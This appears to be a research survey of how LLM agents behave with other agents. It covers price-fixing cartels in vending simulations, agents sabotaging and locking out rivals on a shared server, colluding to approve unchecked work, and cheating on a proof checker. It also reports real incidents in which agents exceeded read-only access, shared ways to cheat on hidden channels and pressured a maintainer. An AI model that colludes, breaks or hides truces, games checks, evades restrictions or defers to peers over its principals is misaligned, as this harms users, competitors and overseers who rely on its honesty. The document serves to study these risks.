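Each seller in a price agreement gives up sales it could win by charging less, and relies on the others to do the same. The checking experiments measured this kind of reliance. No court will enforce an agreement to fix prices, so the sellers can maintain it only by retaliating against whoever breaks it.

Pricing makes a good test because each behaviour corresponds to a visible price change. Undercutting the agreed price is a defection, a cut in reply can be retaliation, and going back to the old price afterwards is forgiveness. Sellers who can see one another's prices can also settle at a high price without talking, which economists call tacit collusion.

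### What a one-cent cut earns

Suppose three operators run vending machines side by side and have agreed to charge $2.15 a can. Each operator pays $1.00 a can. Customers buy 90 cans a day from the cheapest machine, and divide evenly between machines that tie for the lowest price.

| Prices | Undercutter's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $34.50 | $34.50 |
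| One charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $102.60 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $34.20 | $34.20 |
| All charge $1.00 | $0 | $0 |

The undercutter gains $68.10 from the cut on the first day. If the rivals match it the next morning, the undercutter earns 30 cents a day less than under the agreement, so losing that gain would take 227 days. Matching wins back the rivals' customers but hardly punishes the undercutter. In a price war where all three sold at cost for two days and then went back to $2.15, each would lose $69.00, slightly more than the undercutter gained.

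The speed of retaliation matters more than its severity here. If the rivals match the cut before any customers arrive, the undercutter earns $34.20 instead of $34.50 and never gains from the cut. Sellers that can immediately see and copy one another's prices can therefore keep prices high without making threats.

Price agreements are harder to sustain among more sellers, because a seller who undercuts the others can take customers from all of them. If one cut sets off a permanent price war, a self-interested seller among *n* keeps to the agreement only when the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight.

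A price match is also ambiguous evidence of retaliation, like a defection after a defection in the prisoner's dilemma. A seller that has lost all its customers will match the new price whether or not it wants to punish the undercutter. A cut far below the undercutter's price, which costs both sellers money, is stronger evidence.

### How earlier work tested for punishment

Researchers first saw this pattern in Q-learning programs, which are much simpler than language models. These programs begin with no knowledge of markets and learn by trial and error which price pays best after each set of recent prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites as the canonical evidence a 2020 simulation study by Calvano and colleagues, in which such programs kept prices above the competitive level without communicating.

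High prices alone don't establish collusion, because the programs might simply have failed to learn to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then returned to the old level over several periods. Yao and colleagues similarly forced a betrayal in a quantity-setting game between Gemini agents.

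Unlike Q-learning programs, language models are trained on text about cartels and price wars before their first move. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in oligopolies, markets with only a few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own, and similar results appeared in auctions. To look for punishment, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' reasoning about the risk of a price war and their responses to competitors' past prices. They found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

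The agents' worry about a price war could keep prices high even if none ever happened, so the absence of one isn't evidence that they ignore the threat. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose. An operator could therefore encourage collusion without meaning to.

Sellers can collude without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to make ended up dividing the market between them. In Yao and colleagues' game, two firms would earn 56.25 each whether both made 3.75 units of each of two products or each made 7.5 units of a different one. But dividing the market is easier to police, because any sale of the other firm's product is a breach, while a little extra output when both firms make both products can pass for an ordinary adjustment.

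### Price floors by round 3

Anthropic tested current agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Each experiment had between three and eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each aimed to maximise their own profit. Economic theory predicts that if such sellers meet only once, they will undercut one another until the price is close to 10.

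With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. In round 1, one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agent would cover which niche. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched prices to the penny. Anthropic treats this as continued collusion, and the board does let sellers see rivals' prices quickly enough to make undercutting pointless.

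But theory also predicts identical prices under fierce competition, when every seller has cut its price to cost. The price level distinguishes a price agreement from competition, and Anthropic published no prices for this game. It also didn't name the models, say how many times it ran the game, or report any test with a forced price cut. The price floors are firmer evidence because the agents wrote them down.

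Anthropic links the result to the tendency of similar agents to make the same choices. If so, some of the matching may come from the agents' similarity rather than from restraint, and a market with several different models would be a harder test.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs such a market. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a single agent starts with $500 and operates a simulated vending machine for a year. Over 3,000 to 6,000 messages, it finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers customers' complaints. The agent is told in its prompt that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

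Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these agents at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a one-cent price cut is nearly as profitable as in the example above.

| Round in 2026 | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals |
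| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices and divided markets, less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 initiated every one; Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

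Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' post, reports that in February Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism quotes the model as commenting afterwards, "My pricing coordination worked!"

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a game from the May round in which Opus 4.8 joined a price agreement, raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". When a rival called Eastport went below the agreed prices, Opus 4.8 warned that a full price war would ruin Eastport first, because Opus 4.8 and a third seller had larger reserves. It then asked Eastport to restore its prices and promised to keep its own steady.

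That message contains the main parts of a reciprocal strategy. The sender names the defection, threatens a punishment, explains why it would hurt the target more than the sender, and offers a way back to cooperation. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 made such threats frequently, so threatening retaliation was part of how it ran a cartel in these games. But a threat costs less than a price war, and only an actual price war would show whether Opus 4.8 was willing to accept the losses.

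In the June round, Fable 5 started every price agreement in the five games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also compares it with Opus 4.8 in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one comparison in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

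### A floor of $2.15

In the July round, Opus 5, Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, competed on a busy San Francisco street and emailed one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol suggested a minimum price of $2.15 and soon charged $2.14.

Proposing a floor and then undercutting it by a cent pays better than undercutting without an agreement. The proposal brings rivals up to a known price, so the proposer can take their customers by giving up only one cent a can. A rival that honours the floor loses nearly all its sales. If it matches Sol's $2.14, it wins back its share, but Sol keeps what it earned in the meantime and can go to $2.13 next. If it cuts deeply, it punishes both Sol and the third seller, which may have done nothing wrong.

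The truces among the other agents failed too. Opus 5 abandoned one with Kimi K3 and didn't say so for a week, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, while both rivals kept undercutting Kimi K3. A truce that one side has secretly left can be worse than no truce, because the other side may still be keeping its price high. Kimi K3 could have limited the damage by watching its rivals' prices instead of relying on their word.

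Andon Labs counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These are totals over all the games, so they don't show what share of its truces each model broke. Opus 5 took part in price agreements in every game and may have had more truces to break. If it made 30 truces and Kimi K3 made two, for example, Kimi K3 would have broken a larger share. The counts do show that Opus 5 repeatedly broke its agreements.

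Opus 5 also changed tactics over the simulated year. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors anyway and suggested that the sellers split the products between them. US law treats dividing a market among competitors as seriously as fixing prices, even when the proposal names no price.

It also started selling wholesale without being told to, offering rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechFeed describes this as using supply as leverage. Unlike a price war, withdrawing a discount lets a wholesaler punish one disobedient seller at little cost to itself and none to the sellers that comply. Andon Labs had seen Fable 5 make a similar plan to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

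Agents also appealed to a manager, who never intervened, so a cheated seller could respond only with its own prices and emails. The Arena has a tool for reporting another agent's unfair behaviour, which Opus 4.8 mentioned in May while deciding whether to collude.

### What breaking truces earned

Some press reports are misleading about whether Opus 5's conduct was profitable. Vending Times writes that Opus 5 finished the competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard shows that this figure is its score in the single-player test, where it had no rivals.

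| Model | Alone | In the July Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |

Kimi K3 finished the July round with about $3,200. Opus 5 led Sol by about $1,600 when each played alone but trailed it slightly when they competed. Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the Arena and didn't win, but a $400 gap over six games is too small to show that breaking them made it lose.

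The September round, which had no price agreements, was more profitable than the July round. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Together they earned about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 for the three agents in July. Much of the increase probably reflects stronger models, since GPT-6 Sol also earned about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol when playing alone. But the comparison does not support the idea that the July agents profited much from agreements they kept breaking.

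Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times in September and rejected it each time, but it had not become honest in general. It invented a price history to pressure a supplier and still refused refunds to customers. Grok 4.7 lied to both its rivals and its suppliers.

### Few games, no police and a profit target

Each round has four to six games, and the agents within a game respond to one another, so thousands of messages provide only a handful of independent observations. The line-up of models also changes every round. GPT-5.5 joined price cartels when it played against Opus 4.7 in an earlier round, but turned down every invitation from Fable 5 in June. A difference between two rounds can come from the model, its rivals or which agent happened to send the first email.

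The price cuts aren't experimentally controlled either. A scripted seller that agreed to a price floor, undercut it once and then restored its price would show whether agents punish and forgive, as the forced cut did for the Q-learning programs. Running the same games with and without email would show how much of the coordination depends on communication.

The lack of enforcement also limits the conclusions. The prompt rewards only money and the manager never responded, so the Arena measures what agents do when collusion is possible and unpunished. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to fear the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. In one case Opus 4.8 skipped an agreement as "probably against the rules". A model that avoids collusion out of fear might behave well only under a credible regulator, and the July design doesn't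 include one.

The agents may also have known that they were in a simulation. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because customers were only part of the simulation. Such awareness can make a model behave worse because it thinks nobody is harmed, or better, as when Opus 4.8 wondered what penalties the simulation might contain. Fable 5 at first refused to fix prices because it was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered passing off an agreement as "market stabilization".

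According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from real operations as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. If they can't, a habit of colluding in simulations could carry over to real shops. This is a reason for caution, not evidence that it happens. Anthropic's own audits of Opus 5 alone found unusually little deception, so the two kinds of test gave different results for the same model.

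The reply to the complaint about profit instructions is stronger, because companies deploy agents to make money and will give them sales and profit targets much like the Arena's. TechRepublic argues that an agent with a hard target and nobody to take problems to may learn that complaints and ethical limits don't change the outcome. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models already invent businesses and compete for profit in the real world.

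Those businesses have not yet provided a test of whether collusion carries over. In December 2026 the benchmark's page listed 15 of them, selling things such as funeral programmes and visits from Santa. None had made more than four sales, and all were losing money. They also sell different things, so they have no common price to fix.

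## Agents sharing systems and tasks: conflict, truces, collusion and whistleblowing

Agents that share a computer can do more to each other than the vending-machine sellers could. They can stop each other's programs, overwrite each other's work or lock each other out. They can also approve each other's work, copy each other's methods and report each other. Their prompts don't include a table of payoffs, so each agent has to use the traces the others leave on the machine to infer what they want.

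### Three agents on one server

In Anthropic's conflict experiment, three copies of one Claude model shared a server that ran a Python program. Each copy had instructions to convert the program to a different language from the others, so at most one could succeed. No agent knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

The first harm in such an episode can only be accidental. One agent installs its version, a second replaces it while following its own instructions, and the first finds its work gone for no visible reason. Agents of every model quickly assumed that somebody was impeding them on purpose. They protected their own version and attacked the others', and an agent could easily mistake a rival's defence for more aggression.

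Two tit-for-tat players can get stuck in the same way after one mistaken defection, but the agents on the server had tools that made the cycle harder to stop. Some wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rivals' programs and shut them down. Like grim trigger, such a script keeps punishing the rival regardless of its later behaviour, even if the agent that wrote the script tries to make peace. Others disguised their programs as a rival's. With three agents, this can lead the victim to retaliate against the one that did nothing.

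The agents modelled their opponents poorly. Their rivals were copies of themselves, so an agent could have correctly explained its rivals' behaviour by asking what instructions would make it act the same way. Anthropic traces the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals.

### How the fights ended

Anthropic counted an episode with three agents as settled by force if one locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

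Agents made truces by leaving messages in shared files or in the notes that accompany code changes. They explained their conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their hostile programs and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". Forgiveness took more than one cooperative move here, because each agent also had to undo its earlier sabotage.

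The truce rate records only how an episode ends, so it doesn't measure how gently a model behaves. Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace. Anthropic's truce count also includes some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent ended the conflict by force and then reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly. Counting lockouts per episode, whatever the ending, would measure restraint better.

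A truce between agents can also fail their users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust privately looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave up the jobs their users had assigned, honouring an unenforceable agreement that no user had approved.

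Agents can also overload a shared system without any hostility. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Sending more requests helps an agent only if the others hold back, and copies of one model tend to make the same choice.

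Some newer models avoided conflicting changes mainly by working on separate files. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes into the shared code, but each worked mostly on its own files. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files and abandoned many changes that conflicted. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and merged most of their changes. Agents in the conflict experiment could not separate their work this way because they shared a single server.

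### Approving work that nobody has checked

Companies increasingly have one agent check another's work, but the agents may collude. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang of Stanford and Georgia Tech studied how this checking breaks down. Pairs of agents worked through ten episodes. In each, both agents did their own task, such as testing Python code or extracting records, and then accepted or rejected their partner's work.

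The rule allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete work log. But the agents could exchange at most about 1,000 characters per episode, while the logs averaged 5,289, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article about the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. An agent that followed the rule therefore had to reject every time.

The pair shared 10 points for every verdict that matched the truth. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *PROVE* that if the partner is right with probability *p*, accepting without the log earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*), so accepting earns more whenever *p* is above 1/2. For the model they studied, Qwen3.6-27B, *p* was 0.87.

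| Verdicts without the logs | Pair's expected points per episode |
|---|---|
| Both reject, as the rule requires | 2.6 |
| One accepts, one rejects | 10.0 |
| Both accept | 17.4 |

Shi, Zhang and Yang call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the logs. Across ten models, 93.6% of the ten-episode sequences contained at least one collusive episode, though the first episode was never collusive. About two thirds of all episodes were collusive, and collusion became the norm in 79% of sequences.

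The incentive doesn't explain the differences between models. Luo and colleagues calculated the figures below from ten of the published sequences for each model.

| Model | Collusive episodes | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

Gemma agents colluded about a sixth as much as Gemini 3.7 Flash agents, although they had almost the same incentive to collude, since the two groups' partners were correct about equally often.

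### Three routes to collusion

Some pairs negotiated openly and agreed that, since the log would not fit, both would accept and collect the points. Rzeczpospolita reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90% of trials. In other pairs, one agent broke the rule alone and earned the points, and its partner then lowered its own standard. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5%. In others, both agents separately concluded that they could ignore the rule, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 68% of cases.

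The agents' private notes show how they stopped following the rule. After each episode, an agent wrote a reflection that stayed in its memory. If it had rejected correct work, as the rule required, the software told it that its verdict was wrong just before it wrote the reflection. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a note loosening the rule before they first accepted work without a log. Among agents that were still rejecting such work, 64% accepted it in the next episode after a loosening note, compared with 11% after any other note. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%.

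Shi, Zhang and Yang also tried rewarding the agents simply for accepting. Collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash then fell from 72% to zero, although breaking the rule was still rewarded. Rzeczpospolita infers that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by a higher aim, such as an accurate verdict. The loosening notes fit that reading, because the original feedback let an agent reason that the rule's purpose was accuracy.

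### Collusion that needs no threats

Agents in the checking game gain nothing by defecting, unlike sellers in a price agreement. Accepting adds 7.4 points to the pair's expected total whatever the partner does, so neither agent has to reward or punish the other.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues supports this account. They paired an ordinary Qwen agent with a copy they had trained to follow the rule, which accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. The ordinary agent hardly reciprocated, still accepting without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another ordinary agent.

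Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what keeps the behaviour going. Pairs of agents played a version of the game with only code-checking tasks and shorter conversations. Cahyono saved each pair's history when both agents had accepted for the second time, then resumed it with one change. The test used 15 histories for each of three models.

| Change after collusion had formed | Measure | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
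|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | Both accept | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | Both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | Remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | Newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | Both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent helps separate trust in a particular partner from a general habit. If the remaining agent accepted work because its old partner had a good record, it should be more careful with a stranger. Cahyono told GPT-6 Luna agents that their partner was new and remembered nothing. They accepted just as often as agents that didn't know, and none of the 146 reasons they gave mentioned the change. The partner still had some influence. The remaining Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often beside a newcomer that kept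 rejecting than beside their old partners, which had also colluded.

The colluding agents seem to have kept a conclusion, that a summary is sufficient evidence, more than a pattern of moves or an opinion of their partner. When Cahyono cut some histories before the first joint acceptance and changed the rule so that a summary was enough, 88 of the first 90 verdicts were acceptances, even though the remaining record was mostly rejections.

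Deleting the agents' private notes reduced collusion only slightly, to 66%, 100% and 90%. The notes may matter more for starting collusion than for continuing it, since the agents could still see their earlier verdicts and the reasons they had given. Deleting past conversations ended collusion between GPT-6 Luna agents but had no effect on DeepSeek agents. Collusion fell to 22% among Gemini pairs without an explicit agreement but stayed at 96% among the five pairs with one. An agreement made in conversation can outlast the deletion of that conversation if the agents have repeated it elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts.

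While the reward was still in place, a newcomer soon learned to accept too. When one GPT-6 Luna colluder remained, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were fresh. For Gemini agents, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek agents colluded again in every run in both conditions.

Cahyono also told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, which removed the cause of the collusion, and planted faulty work. The former colluders accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. They resumed proper checking once they could, so their earlier conduct looks more like a workaround for an impossible rule than an agreement to approve anything. But the workaround let mistakes through in the original version of the game, where 10.5% of the untrained Qwen agents' verdicts accepted incorrect work. Agents could only accept or reject work,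 so they could not refer the impossible rule to a person.

Cahyono's rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because every saved pair had already colluded within its first ten episodes. Pairs that take longer to start colluding might also stop more easily.

### One hundred agents and a faulty checker

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published by Google DeepMind in September 2026, describes a larger case of rule-breaking. The researchers gave 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared list of 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a library that automatically received every accepted proof. Once one agent's proof of a statement was accepted, that statement was closed to the others. In the prompt, the researchers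 forbade cheating and warned that agents who cheated would get no credit.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents proved 37 statements honestly in 57 minutes. An agent called prover-theta then found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols inside its own file. The text of the theorem stayed the same, so the checker passed it, but the theorem was now trivially true. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" the remaining 34 statements.

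Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 exposed or protested against the cheating and 14 joined in, nine without hesitation and five after first refusing. The other 62 agents never noticed it.

The five converts started cheating for two reasons. They saw fraudulent proofs pass without consequence, and one concluded that the threat in the prompt was "a bluff". They were also losing. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes agents that tried to compete honestly while others closed problem after problem with fake proofs. The converts imitated the cheats to protect their share of a shrinking pool of problems. This differs from retaliation because their cheating took problems from honest agents as much as from cheats.

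Some objectors gave up their chance of credit. An agent called prover-beta messaged three others about the fraud, filed reports and stopped working until the organisers restored order. Another, prover-rho, confirmed by testing that the trick worked, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and left. These agents may have given up little by protesting, because the remaining problems were disappearing within minutes.

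The protests didn't stop the cheating. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 472* that the agents couldn't dispute a proof, remove one from the library or penalise a cheat. They sent their complaints to a feedback channel that nobody was monitoring. In repeated-game terms, they could detect defection but couldn't punish it, so exposure gave the cheats no reason to stop.

It also gave them little reason to retaliate, because the accusations threatened neither their credit nor their access. The detailed accounts by Clark and Kumari describe no cheating agent attacking its accuser, but this is weak evidence about whether exposed agents would counter-attack if they had more to lose. Some agents cheated and then sent the organisers a technical description of the flaw.

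At least one objector, Prover-phi, wrote that the organisers had planted the problems to see whether agents would cheat. A model may protest more readily if it thinks someone is grading its honesty. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but all 100 agents used the same model, and agents using a different model might divide differently.

### Whether one cheat causes another

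DeepMind's agents all faced the same weak checker, so some of them might have found the trick without seeing it in the library. Two later experiments deal with this problem.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the researchers trained two open models to reward hack, which means passing the tests without doing the task properly. They then gave code from these models as reference material to agents that hadn't been trained to reward hack. Some agents based on leading closed models learned to do so from the code alone. Most agents based on open models did not, although Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.8-27B did. The researchers explain that an agent must be able to reproduce a trick and willing to use it, so low rates among weaker models don't necessarily mean they are more honest.

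*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that, among ordinary models, a single accepted cheat spread through teams of coding agents that seldom cheated when they worked alone. Agents could see in the shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the system had approved the result. Seeing the same two things led agents in DeepMind's run to start cheating. In the checking game, the second partner also followed the first after seeing it rewarded.

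DeepMind nevertheless argues against cutting communication between agents. According to *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* in The Indian Express, the paper warns that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, and recommends open channels that people monitor, along with penalties that grow with repeated offences. Visible records let the objectors find the fraud, but other agents also learned from them how to commit it, and by the end the cheats had taken every remaining problem. The evidence supports monitoring and penalties more clearly than it supports open channels.

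### Cases from outside controlled experiments

Cases from real systems come to light because something went wrong, so they show what can happen but not how often. Anthropic says behaviour it saw in real deployments inspired its conflict experiment, but gives no details of that behaviour.

The best-documented case of agents colluding on a shared system is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents that were meant to work in isolation used an internal store of software packages as a message board. Some of the test problems were impossible to solve. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared ways to cheat, divided up the work and broke into Hugging Face as part of that effort. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective," and eventually agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its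 own task.

Anderson's review of recent incidents reports no evidence that any of these agents tried to stop or report the others, whereas 24 agents did in DeepMind's run. Anderson suggests that this reflects which agents found the hidden board rather than the models' characters, since an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. DeepMind's library was open to every agent. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models with weaker refusals on cybersecurity requests.

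OpenAI thinks that training agents to work as subordinates of other agents made them more likely to defer to their peers. If so, the agents' trust was poorly calibrated, because they treated an anonymous message from a peer as an instruction. Anderson also argues that groups will drift towards more ambitious aims than their members have, since an agent with a big goal has more need to recruit others. The Hugging Face case gives that argument little support, because although the agents went to extraordinary lengths, their only aim throughout was to get the answers to their tests.

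METR (2026), the research nonprofit that investigated the attack, warns that its data lacked a small part of the agents' messages. It also had over a thousand very long transcripts to study, so it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Clark describes a smaller case from a few weeks earlier, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made some 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and pass on ways around their restrictions.

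Anthropic's models have also coordinated without permission. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Anderson writes that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions online during a safety evaluation. Copies of Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, coordinated across test runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created, according to Anderson.

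Outsiders can also exploit trust between agents. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude split the operation into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Each agent took its task at face value. Anderson uses the case to argue that a monitor watching one agent at a time will miss harm that comes from the tasks combined.

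The clearest public case of an agent retaliating against someone who rejected its work involves a human target rather than another agent. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the submission. Willison (2026) reports that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code only because an AI agent had written it.

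The post resembles a counter-attack by an exposed agent, because it targeted Shambaugh, who was enforcing the project's standards. But he had only declined the agent's code, which is much milder than catching it in a lie. He regards the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

It is less clear how much of this the agent did by itself. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. AI Incident Database's *Report 6893* (2026) says only that the agent "allegedly" published the post. 404 Media reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a large amount of human activity presented as AI behaviour. If the operator wrote the agent's personality to be combative, or suggested the post, this would be a case of a person retaliating through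 an agent.

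## The same models tested alone and in groups

The incidents on shared systems show agents misbehaving in groups, but they don't show that the group caused it. The same model might have misbehaved alone, given the same task and incentives. Researchers can check this by running the same model alone and as a team.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models alone and in groups on 12 tasks set in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams achieved more of the business goals than single agents but followed the ethical specifications less closely. The gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals. This check matters because an agent that refuses a questionable job can score well on ethics without doing any work.

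### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A matched comparison changes only whether the agent works alone, and keeps the same model, task, instructions, total compute and opportunity to misbehave. The model and task are easy to match, but instructions are harder because each team member needs a role, and a role can change how an agent understands its job. Splitting the work can also split the information, as in the groups that failed because members kept decisive facts to themselves.

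Compute is hard to match because there is no agreed measure of it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and teams the same requested budget of thinking tokens, the units of text that a model uses to reason before it answers. The study matched requested budgets because the reported token counts were unreliable. On one set of questions, a team of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents scored 46% against a single agent's 33% with a budget of 100 tokens, but 51% against 55% with a budget of 1,000. The team also wrote about twice as much visible text at the largest budget. According to *PACE* (2026), the 100-token budget cut off the reasoning of both single agents and teams. *PACE* also attributes the conflict between this study and an earlier one partly to the earlier study's matching the number of steps instead.

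A team also has more opportunities to misbehave. If each agent makes some error 5% of the time, at least one member of a nine-agent team will make it 37% of the time, even if the agents don't affect one another.

### Three explanations for a gap

Some behaviour is only possible with other agents. A lone seller can't make a price agreement, and an agent can't retaliate if nobody has harmed it. Even a well-designed test will miss such behaviour if it includes no other agents.

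The model may instead have a tendency that the single-agent test failed to bring out. For example, it might break a rule whenever a trusted source, such as another agent, a person or a document, recommends doing so. A test that contains no such recommendation won't reveal the tendency.

The group may also behave worse simply because its members process more text and have more chances to err. Four comparisons help separate these explanations.

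| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Run a single agent several times and count a failure if any run fails | If the failure rate matches the group's, extra chances are enough to explain the gap |
| Have one agent work through every role in one context | If it misbehaves as often as the group, the extra steps and text are enough without separate agents |
| Give one agent recorded messages from the other members | If it misbehaves as often as the group, the plain single-agent test failed to elicit a tendency |
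| Keep every individual prompt the same but change who is grouped with whom | If only the group results change, the cause is how the members' choices combine |

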